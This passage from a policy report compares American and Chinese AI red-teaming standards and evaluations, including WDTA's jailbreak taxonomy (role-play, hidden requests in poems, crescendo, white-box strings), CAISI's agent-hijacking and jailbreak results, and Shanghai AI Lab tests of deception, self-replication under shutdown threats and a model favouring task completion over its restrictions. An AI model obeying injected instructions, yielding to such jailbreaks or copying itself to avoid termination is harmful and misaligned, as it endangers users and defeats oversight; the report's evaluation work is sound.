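| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing automatic. The government may designate the model and help choose who gets it first | The developer can't release the model until it passes |

A mandatory pass rate holds every developer to the same minimum, but it gives them a strong reason to train for the test. American developers have less reason to do so, because a bad result doesn't block a release. They may also be more willing to reveal weaknesses to testers who cannot punish them. But a developer that wants to hide weaknesses can decline the test, or release the model despite a bad result.

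The difference would also affect an exchange of test methods. Under the June order, no score on the cyber benchmark would make Washington stop a release, and American officials could not discuss the benchmark in detail with Chinese officials because it is classified. NIST's taxonomy and its guidance on uncertainty would be much easier to discuss because they are already public.

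## Standards drafted by both countries in ISO/IEC and in an industry body

American and Chinese experts already draft AI testing standards together in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, and in the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), an industry body registered in Geneva. The subcommittee works slowly and has not yet published anything specifically on red teaming. WDTA published a method for attacking language models in April 2024, only a year after its founding, but some very weak models could receive the highest score under it.

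### From proposal to published standard

Each country has one vote in SC 42, cast by its national member. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two bodies' rule book, an international standard goes through these steps:

1. Someone, usually a national member, proposes a project. The subcommittee votes on it, and several members must promise experts.
2. A working group writes a draft.
3. The subcommittee's members comment on the draft, sometimes in several rounds.
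4. National members vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the subcommittee's participating members that vote are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count.
5. If the comments lead to technical changes, members vote again on the final text.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

The whole process typically takes about three years. A technical specification, a less formal document for subjects that are still developing, does not go to the wider national vote. It needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote.

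Suppose 30 participating members vote on a draft standard and none abstains. Eight votes against would defeat it, even with 22 in favour. The United States or China would therefore need seven other members to help block a test method it disliked, and at least 22 others to get one adopted. A country can probably influence the text more by supplying the people who write it than by voting.

The subcommittee's secretariat, which manages its documents and votes, is American, and ANSI's name is on the cover of ISO's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025). The project began on 22 August 2023, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a listing by Germany's standards institute. ISO registered the text as a draft international standard more than 27 months later, on 2 December 2025, and the national vote had closed by June 2026.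 CAISI's hijacking tests and Gray Swan's 2025 competition took place while the working group was still drafting.

SC 42 is better placed to write rules on counting, sampling and reporting than to maintain a collection of attacks, because delay does less harm to rules based on arithmetic that will be the same in ten years. A list of effective jailbreaks can be out of date in months.

### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

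The draft is the third part of ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods.

Testers of the road-sign camera could use all three methods. With a statistical method, they might photograph 2,000 signs in fog and report the share the camera reads correctly, along with a margin of error. With an empirical method, they might drive the camera around a city for a month and have engineers judge how well it copes. With a formal method, they would determine mathematically whether any change within a stated limit can make the camera misread a particular picture.

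Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is a full international standard on formal methods. It explains how to choose and use tools such as solvers, which search for an input that meets stated conditions, and abstract interpretation, which tracks the range of values that each part of a network can take. These tools can produce a proof, a counterexample or neither.

The linear classifier described earlier illustrates the first two results. An attacker could lower a picture's score by at most 1.0, and the classifier's answer changed at zero. A picture with a score of 1.5 is provably safe because its score can't fall below 0.5. For a picture with a score of 0.5, the same calculation produces an altered picture that the classifier gets wrong.

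A result can be inconclusive even when the network is safe. Suppose one part of a network makes two copies of a pixel's value and subtracts one from the other, so the result is always zero. If the pixel can have any value from 0 to 1, a program that tracks only ranges will calculate that the difference lies between −1 and 1. If the network's answer would change at a difference of 0.5, the program can't prove that the answer stays the same. In a large network, many such overestimates build up, and the final range is often too wide to prove anything.

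Proofs and counterexamples would suit two rivals. An American laboratory could check a Chinese counterexample as quickly as any other successful attack on a classifier. To check a proof, it would also need the network's parameters, which the owner of a closed model is unlikely to share. Part 2 is of little use for chatbots, because language has no equivalent of a limit on pixel changes.

ISO describes Part 3 as a 16-page guide to selecting, applying and managing statistical methods. These methods can measure robustness to fog or a dirty lens, but they can measure robustness to an attacker only if the sample consists of attacks.

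### Red teaming in the 42119 series

A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, applies an established family of software-testing standards to AI. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) is an overview that covers documentation, data quality, model testing and risk-based testing, in which testers put the most effort into the failures that would matter most. Part 3 covers verification and validation.

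ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, on red teaming, is the part closest to adversarial testing. Its scope includes definitions, the choice of objectives and attack vectors, and methods for planning and running a red-team exercise. Work began in April 2025, and in August 2026 DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage of drafting.

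Part 7 will be "technology-agnostic guidance", meant for all kinds of AI systems. It could give American and Chinese testers the same vocabulary and sequence of steps. However, such general guidance may well not specify how many attempts testers should make or how they should count successes.

Part 8 is a better place for such rules because it covers only systems that take text and produce text. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, it will contain requirements as well as guidance, and methods for analysing, interpreting and documenting results. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed it for an SC 42 meeting of more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China. A proposal from a third country is probably easier for both to support. But Part 8 builds on Part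 7, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, so delays to the red-teaming guidance could also delay Part 8.

| Document | Subject | Type | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24029-1 | Overview of robustness assessment | Technical report | Published in 2021 |
| 24029-2 | Formal methods | International standard | Published in August 2023 |
| 24029-3 | Statistical methods | International standard | National vote closed by June 2026 |
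| 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | Technical specification | Published in November 2025 |
| 42119-7 | Red teaming | Technical specification | Approved work item in August 2026 |
| 42119-8 | Text systems that use generative AI | Technical specification | Approved work item with a working-group draft in June 2026 |

### Export controls on standards work

An American engineer who explains unpublished technology to a foreign colleague may be exporting it under US law. This became a problem for standards committees in May 2019, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei to the Entity List. Huawei regularly took part in standards work, including on 5G mobile networks. American companies need a licence to send listed organisations goods, software or technology that the export regulations cover.

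The US government began making exceptions within a week (Federal Register, 2024). A temporary licence let American companies keep working on 5G standards alongside Huawei. In June 2020, as the licence neared expiry, BIS issued a rule that allowed companies to release some low-level technology and software to Huawei in standards organisations.

The 2020 rule covered only Huawei and its affiliates, but other companies on the Entity List attended the same meetings. According to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, companies were unsure whether the presence of certain participants could make a technical conversation break the rules. American companies stopped sharing information in some international bodies, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a less suitable place to meet.

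BIS extended the exemption to many other listed companies in September 2022, but still left out more than 400 organisations that it had listed under different provisions since June 2020. One commenter expected its lawyers to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed company might be present. Others warned that rivals would write the standards without American input, and that a listed company shut out of a committee might keep quiet about security flaws it had found.

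The current rule dates from July 2024. BIS concluded that losing American participation was a bigger threat to national security than the limited release of low-level technology. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Major Update to U.S. Leadership in Global Standards* (2024) presents the change as a way to strengthen American leadership. The exemptions began in Trump's first term, although Siddiqui and colleagues credit the Biden administration with creating them.

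Under the text in force in August 2026, as published by BIS, a release of technology or software falls outside the export regulations if it meets two conditions:

- The technology or software is in one of the listed categories, which are mostly those under the lightest controls, plus some encryption items.
- The standard is already published, or the participants intend to publish it.

The exemption covers testing products against a standard as well as writing one. The standard may also be mandatory, which the 2022 rule did not allow.

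If an American engineer in an SC 42 working group wants to show a Huawei engineer unpublished software that counts successful jailbreaks, an exemption lets her do so without a licence, provided the software is under only the lightest controls and the group plans to publish a standard. The exemption would not apply if the two later exchanged similar software for a private project. It also would not cover the parameters of a controlled AI model, which the regulations list in a separate category. The exemption therefore removes an obstacle to agreeing on a test method, but a joint test could still need a licence.

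### Who wrote the industry method

WDTA's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024), numbered AI-STR-02, names 17 lead authors. All of them worked for Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company behind the payment service Alipay.

The 13 reviewers were a more mixed group. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the payments company Global Payments each had one, as did the University of Chicago, Carnegie Mellon and Georgetown. The others came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the security company Reco AI, a Beijing technology company, WDTA itself and the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Two of the three co-chairs of the working group responsible for WDTA's series worked for OpenAI and Anthropic.

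News reports made the drafting sound more evenly shared. TechNode's *Ant Baidu and Tencent partner with US AI firms on UN's first* (2024) reported that Ant, Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent had worked with OpenAI, Meta and others on two documents, including this method. But the method's list of contributors includes no one from Baidu, iFlytek or Tencent. They may have worked on another document released at the same time. *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (Huang and Frase, 2024) covers applications built on language models, and neither lead author worked for Ant.

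American experts therefore had a chance to object to Ant's method, but they did not lead the writing. A reviewer's name on the list does not mean the reviewer's employer endorsed the result.

### Attack levels and scores

The method classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. The weights in the table are WDTA's examples, and a laboratory can choose others.

| Level | What the attacker has | Example | Minimum prompts | Weight, closed model | Weight, open-weight model |
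|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, random | No special knowledge | Ordinary questions, reworded in bulk | 450 | 40% | 40% |
| L2, blind-box | Knowledge of common tricks | Tell the model to act as a chatbot without restrictions | 450 | 40% | 40% |
| L3, black-box | The model's replies, or an open-weight model to practise on | Have another model keep rewriting the prompt | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| L4, white-box | The model's parameters | Calculate a string of text that makes the model comply | 100 | None | 10% |

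L2 has the greatest variety of attacks. Testers can give the model a false premise, hide a request inside a poem or a nested story, or use misspellings that look or sound like forbidden words. In a "crescendo" attack, they start with harmless questions and work up to a harmful one. At L3, unlike L2, the attacker can learn from the model's replies. NIST's term "black-box" would cover both levels.

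For each level, testers calculate the attack success rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of prompts. They multiply each rate by its weight, add the results and subtract the total from 100%. A score above 90 is "outstanding", 80 to 90 is "good", 60 to 80 is "qualified" and anything lower is "normal".

Suppose an open-weight model resists every attack at L1 to L3, but 95% of white-box attacks succeed. Its weighted attack success rate is 9.5%, so it scores 90.5 and is rated "outstanding", even though anyone with the necessary skill could download it and carry out the white-box attacks. A closed model that resisted every L1 and L2 attack but failed 45% of L3 attacks would score 91. Attackers choose the method that works, so an average across methods is a poor measure of how well a model would resist them. A laboratory could avoid this problem by publishing the rate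 for each level and basing the rating on the worst one.

A chatbot that refused every prompt would score 100. WDTA also measures a decline rate, the share of prompts the model refuses, but leaves it out of the score. Unlike the earlier Chinese example, the method has no test that limits refusals of harmless questions.

The method doesn't specify how many times testers should repeat a prompt or may rewrite one at L3, so one laboratory could stop after three rewrites and another after 300. The method allows people or AI models to judge the answers but doesn't require a check of how often the judges are wrong.

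### Sample sizes

WDTA does better than most of the other documents in telling testers how to choose a sample size. It gives the usual formula:

M = z² × R × (1 − R) ÷ E²

M is the number of prompts, R is the expected attack success rate and E is the acceptable error. The value of z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. WDTA wants E to be no more than a fifth of R, so if R is 10%, E is at most two percentage points.

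With these values, the formula gives 864 prompts, but WDTA's table gives 643. For a rate of 1%, the formula gives about 9,500 and the table 7,069. The table's figures match a z of about 1.69, which corresponds to roughly 91% confidence instead of the stated 95%. The error is fairly small, but a laboratory that followed the table would overstate its confidence.

A bigger problem is that WDTA then recommends 1,000 prompts as a good compromise between speed and precision. By its own figures, 1,000 prompts keep the margin of error within a fifth of the attack success rate only if that rate is about 7% or higher. At a rate of 1%, the margin is 0.53 percentage points either way, more than half the rate. Relative to the rate, the results are least precise for the most robust models, which have the lowest rates.

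Most of the 1,000 prompts also go to the two weakest levels. If five of 100 attacks succeed at L3, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. A test of how well a model withstands determined attackers should probably devote most of its prompts to the stronger levels.

### What counts as a failure

WDTA leaves the definition of a risk open because laws and cultures differ. An appendix lists common examples, including discrimination, phishing emails, copyright infringement, terrorism and the poaching of protected plants. It has no separate entry for chemical or biological weapons.

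This openness makes the method easier for laboratories in both countries to use, but they can use different lists of failures, so their scores may not be comparable. One of WDTA's examples of a false premise is a prompt that begins by calling an unnamed government corrupt.

### Agent standards and use

The 2024 method gives no example of a prompt injection hidden in outside material. WDTA (2025) announced a separate standard for testing agents in July 2025. Ant Group led the work with Tsinghua University and China Telecom, according to AntTech's *What Is the New AI Agent Safety Testing Standard*, and more than 20 institutions contributed. Precize's *Single AI Agent Runtime Security Testing Standards* describes the standard as a framework for testing agents that use tools, memory and outside data, at every stage from design to operation.

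The standard covers single agents. Tests of one agent at a time could easily have missed the coordination between agents in the Hugging Face incident.

WDTA's standards have no legal force of their own. BestHub's *WDTA Releases First International Standard for Large‑Model Supply‑Chain Security* describes WDTA as a non-governmental organisation with members including Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Ant and Baidu. According to AntTech's *WDTA Releases International Standards for Generative AI and Large Language Model Safety*, WDTA published the 2024 documents and released them at the annual meeting of a UN commission. TechNode incorrectly reported that the United Nations had published them. Their release at a UN meeting does not mean that UN member states backed them.

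Ant International announced that AlipayHK, a payment app in its network, had become one of the first businesses to obtain a certificate under the 2024 method. Ant International is not a disinterested user of the standard, because Ant Group wrote it and the two companies have operated independently only since 2024. The announcement gives no score. It also describes the certificate as covering risks throughout a model's life, including non-compliant suppliers, but the method mainly tests attacks on a finished model.

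WDTA claimed in 2025 that pilot certifications of agents were under way in finance and healthcare, but it did not name the companies. Use by an American developer or a government regulator would be much better evidence that the standards have caught on.

### Comparing the two routes

WDTA has moved faster than SC 42. It published its first two testing standards within about a year of its founding and the agent standard 15 months later. SC 42's red-teaming document was still at an early stage 16 months after work on it began.

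The 2024 method is also more specific than the published scope of the red-teaming document, since it sets minimum sample sizes, a formula and ratings. Because these details are written down, outsiders can find and correct the mistakes. A vaguer document might contain fewer errors but be less useful to a laboratory.

SC 42 has much more legitimacy with governments than an industry body does. Both countries have a vote, other countries can outvote them, and a single company can't supply all the authors and then declare the text an international standard. But because the members have to reach consensus, they may agree on a general description of red teaming more easily than on how many attack attempts a test should include. If they agree only on the general description, American and Chinese laboratories would still have to settle the details between themselves.

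Combining the two routes may work best. An industry group could try out a detailed method for a year, publish the results and then propose the parts that worked to SC 42. WDTA's attack levels and sample-size formula would be reasonable candidates, but not its overall score.

### The dispute over Chinese influence

American officials have long worried that China uses standards bodies to benefit its own companies. If Chinese companies wrote their own technology into a standard, American competitors might have to redesign their products to comply. The 2024 export rule, published in the Federal Register, refers to efforts by "adversarial countries" to coordinate and subsidise activity in these bodies. The passage does not name China or give an example, so it is better evidence of American concern than of what China has done.

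The Chinese company Ant supplied every lead author for WDTA's method, and a business connected to Ant was among the first to receive a certificate. However, the method gives Ant no obvious technical advantage. American reviewers had access to it, and its lenient scoring would help an American model as much as a Chinese one.

Chinese experts have a similar complaint about the United States. Cai Cuihong's warning against risk frameworks that Washington defines alone also applies to standards. The American government openly seeks leadership in international standards, and ANSI holds the SC 42 secretariat. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the first Trump administration positioned NIST to compete with China through international bodies. This does not prove that the United States has abused its position, but Chinese officials could reasonably ask why only Chinese leadership should be suspect.

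American policy also reduced American influence for several years. Four of the organisations that commented on the 2022 export rule said that controls that applied only to American companies let foreign competitors promote their own standards. A country that sends fewer engineers to standards bodies will have less influence there, whatever its rivals do. American companies could increase American influence by supplying drafters as well as reviewers, and the 2024 rule removes much of the legal risk of doing so.

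## How each country has tested the other's models

American and Chinese laboratories have tested each other's models without a shared standard. CAISI evaluates Chinese models for the US government and uses American ones for comparison. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, tests models from both countries for severe risks. The two mostly measure different things. Even on an ordinary science benchmark, which involves no adversarial attack, their scores for one model differ by nearly 12 points.

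### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, but agents running on it were still, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. CAISI also sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

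CAISI's announcement doesn't give the number of trials in either test. "12 times as likely" could mean 60% against 5% or 12% against 1%, a difference that would matter to a company choosing a model. The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be due to chance with any reasonable number of requests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95–100% and 5–12%, which may cover other models or types of request.

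TechRepublic also reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their parameters, not through the developers' services. This can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the parameters of the other models tested.

The hijacking result is probably more important than the jailbreaking result. A criminal who wants DeepSeek's help can retrain the model to stop refusing instead of jailbreaking it, but a hijacker can't alter the model his victim uses, so he has to overcome its resistance.

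### Whether the gap has moved

CAISI has since evaluated several more Chinese models, but most of these evaluations measured the models' capabilities rather than their resistance to attack.

| Model and developer | Published | Compared with American models | Tests of robustness or safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | None |
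| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | None |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to a model about six months older | Hijacking, jailbreaks and refusals |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot), tested with UK AISI | July 2026 | Well behind in cyberattacks | Only whether it refused to help with cyberattacks |

The capability gap may have narrowed a little. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that its cyber abilities matched those of a model only four months older. These are rough matches between individual models, so the two-month difference in the overall gap could easily be noise.

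UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the leading American models. In 41 tasks, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so step 17 is probably less than half of the work. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders.

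The best evidence on robustness comes from GLM-5.2's results in CAISI's hijacking test. The testers used four malicious tasks and hid the instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document. They collected 31 attacks from public sources and used a separate set of scenarios to find the most effective attack against each model for each task and hiding place. They then ran the selected attacks on the main test set, and none hijacked GLM-5.2.

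CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. It ran the search five times per model, with one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 had resisted every public attack, but not every tailored one. It withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

For the jailbreak test, CAISI wrote 30 malicious cyber requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model, again counting only the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

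With a sample of only thirty requests, a model that complies with three could plausibly have a true compliance rate from 2% to 27%. The test can therefore distinguish a very weak model from a strong one, but it can't rank two fairly good ones.

The robustness gap therefore looks smaller than in 2025, at least for Z.ai. The size of the change can't be calculated, because CAISI changed its jailbreak procedure and compared GLM-5.2 with newer American models. Other Chinese companies may not have improved, since DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 appeared less robust than GLM-5.2 when CAISI tested them alongside it.

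Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, has since assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, it found substantial improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, and results close to or level with those of leading closed models in several areas. These improvements would be a big change from 2025 if another laboratory confirmed them. Fangcun also found that the model sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions.

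Outside tests matter more for Chinese models because their developers publish few test results of their own. The American research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

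### Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models: eight Chinese, nine American and one French. It assesses seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. Its method comes from a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

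For each risk, the framework defines a red line, which marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line, which serves as an early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development or release.

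No model crossed a red line in 2025. For cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, none crossed the yellow line either. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in it for deception and self-replication. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. It also found that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were falling gradually in newer models.

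Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the evaluation in February, testing eight Chinese and five American models. They revised the tests for five of the risks and left out biological and chemical weapons and collusion. In one new test, a model is repeatedly threatened with termination and has the chance to copy itself. In another, the researchers found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when flawed examples made up as little as 1–5% of its training data.

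They tested the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with hacking puzzles and 32 simulated environments. The models solved the easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning. That finding is now dated, since Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack less than six months later, though in a different test.

Concordia has also worked with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. People from both organisations contributed to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November.

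Shanghai AI Lab mainly measures what a model could do or might be inclined to do, and the seven risks it assesses do not include agent hijacking. Its zones can't be converted into CAISI's scores. A green rating for cyberattacks means the model stayed below a danger threshold, while CAISI sets no threshold and reports how the model compares with others.

### Two scores for the same model

Shanghai AI Lab and CAISI broadly agree about how capable R1-0528 is. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, it had the highest score of all the models that Shanghai AI Lab tested, and CAISI put it within a point of GPT-5. Both found it further behind on practical tasks. Shanghai AI Lab gave it 50% on a test of agents that use tools, against 61% for OpenAI's o4-mini. CAISI gave it 45% on a set of software repairs, against 63% for GPT-5.

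The table compares scores for the same test. The first two rows compare Shanghai AI Lab's results for R1-0528 with those that CAISI published alongside its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. The last row compares two American figures for GLM-5.2.

| Model and test | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 69.7% (Shanghai AI Lab) | 81.3% (CAISI) |
| R1-0528, MMLU-Pro | 83.6% (Shanghai AI Lab) | 89.0% (CAISI) |
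| GLM-5.2, ExploitBench (developing attacks on software) | 21.4% (CAISI) | 24% (UK AISI and CAISI) |

Settings probably explain part of the difference for R1-0528. Shanghai AI Lab used the default settings of OpenCompass, an open-source testing platform, and took results from its leaderboard where available. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

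The GPQA score could also be a copying error. Shanghai AI Lab gives exactly the same 69.7% to V3-0324, an older DeepSeek model that scored below R1-0528 on every other benchmark in its table, though this may be a coincidence. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap with CAISI, whose later results for this benchmark have a standard error of about two points. R1-0528 is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power could rerun the benchmark to settle the question.

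The two ExploitBench scores differ by 2.6 points, about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. They come from reports published within a week of each other, both involving CAISI, and the later report does not explain the change. If testers with such similar methods differ by that much, officials should disregard a gap of a few points between an American score and a Chinese one.

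### Safeguards and languages

Adversarial tests can vary more than these benchmarks. CAISI tested the robustness of closed American models as the public uses them, including any filters the developer adds around the model. It tested GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without such filters, because a company that runs them on its own machines would get none.

Suppose two models each comply with 40 of 100 jailbroken requests, and one developer adds a filter that blocks 34 of the 40 answers. Testers who follow CAISI's procedure would report a compliance rate of 6% for the filtered model and 40% for the other, although the models themselves are equally robust. Both figures would be correct for a company choosing between using an American service and running a Chinese model on its own computers, but they would not show that American developers train their models better. CAISI did not test Z.ai's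 own service, where the results might have been different.

Comparing two open-weight models avoids the problem, and CAISI's 2025 evaluation included one such American model, gpt-oss. A report could also give two results for each closed model, one with the filters on and one with them off. CAISI already switches the filters off to measure the abilities of some American models, so it could presumably do the same when testing robustness.

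The language of a test can matter as much as filters. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time when asked in Chinese but 7% when asked in English. This test measured political content rather than robustness, but a model's refusals may also vary between languages. An American laboratory that tests only in English and a Chinese one that tests only in Chinese could therefore disagree without either making a mistake.

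### Open models and private tests

Six of the eight Chinese models in the update by Liu and colleagues are open-weight, compared with only one of the five American models. This makes it much easier for Americans to check Chinese models than for the Chinese to check American ones.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website, ran it on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check its setup. It did not need Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai could not see the attacks. A laboratory in Beijing can download the same file and run it again in five years. The laboratory can also try white-box attacks, or remove the model's refusals to see how it would respond to a criminal's requests.

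To test a closed American model, a Chinese laboratory has to send its attacks to the developer's computers. The developer can read them, block the account, change the filters or withdraw the model. If the laboratory reports a jailbreak and the developer fixes it the next day, nobody else can confirm that the jailbreak worked. CAISI can get versions with the filters switched off, but a Chinese laboratory has little chance of getting them. The difference is only partly national, since Google and Meta have released open-weight models, and Alibaba and ByteDance keep some of theirs closed.

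CAISI has made only some of its test materials public. The framework for its January 2025 hijacking experiment is public, but the hijacking scenarios and malicious requests in its GLM-5.2 evaluation are private. A Chinese laboratory could try the public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 with its own requests, but it could not repeat CAISI's test.

CAISI has good reasons to keep some tests private. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, put it level with one that was eight months old. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 44% to 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, but by only 74% to 81% on a public set of software repairs. One explanation is that public tests leak into training data. CAISI's partner Scale AI has made the same argument for private data, according to FedScoop's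 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But the private test may instead be harder, which DeepSeek has no way to check.

### The charge of trade policy

The US government made its DeepSeek evaluation easy to criticize. When it was published, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* repeated the phrase "adversary AI". The evaluation also covered prices and popularity, which matter to a competitor but don't measure security.

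Congress has since linked security and industrial policy more openly. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published in November, warns that the security of Chinese models can differ from that of other models in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. Its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. The chairmen's foreword compares the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked.

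Some Chinese commentators see such reports as a pretext. In September 2026, the magazine 文化纵横 published a translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The magazine's introduction to *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) argues that the "security threats" in the report ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. This was a magazine's view of a think tank, not an official reply to CAISI, but the complaint would also apply to CAISI's work, because the think tank wanted the Commerce Department to assess every major Chinese model for jailbreaks and hijacking within 72 hours of release.

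The three-day deadline would also make the tests worse. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July (NIST, 2026), a month after the model came out. Three days would be enough to run a fixed set of public attacks, which GLM-5.2 withstood completely, but probably not enough to search seriously for new ones.

CAISI's later findings are reasonable evidence against the charge of simple bias. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best one for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and reported that public hijacking attacks had failed against it. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, so it could not pick those on which the model did badly.

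Even a fair test can serve a government's policy through the choice of what to test. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI measures how often they repeat Communist Party narratives. A Chinese institute could design an equally careful test of how often American models repeat U.S. government narratives. Li Xiaojian, the head of Fangcun, was more diplomatic about his company's assessment of DeepSeek, telling Global Times that it was meant to highlight problems common to large models rather than problems specific to DeepSeek.

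American analysts disagree about how to respond to the results. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) rejects both banning advanced Chinese models and ignoring their risks. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that test results drive American decisions at all. She notes that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up. Nobody she asked could say how large a lead would be enough.

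## Joint tests by national AI institutes

Shanghai AI Lab and CAISI tested the same model separately and got different scores. A group of governments has tried to avoid such differences by running tests together. The group started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member in July 2026, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) still counted ten members in November.

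By then the Network had published three joint exercises. The first took place in San Francisco in November 2024, according to the European Commission. The second, published in June 2025, tested conversations with chatbots in several languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested agents and was the largest of the three.

Neither the United States nor China took part in the agent exercise, which is the most detailed example of governments testing AI together. The testers did, however, use CAISI's version of one benchmark.

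South Korea and Singapore have since completed a smaller test of their own. The test, described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), checked whether agents could carry out common multi-step tasks without leaking sensitive data. This seems closer to reliability testing than to adversarial testing.

### The agent exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent exercise in detail. Singapore led tests of data leakage and fraud in nine languages, and UK AISI led tests of cyber abilities. Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The report does not name the models, and it focuses more on the methods than on the scores.

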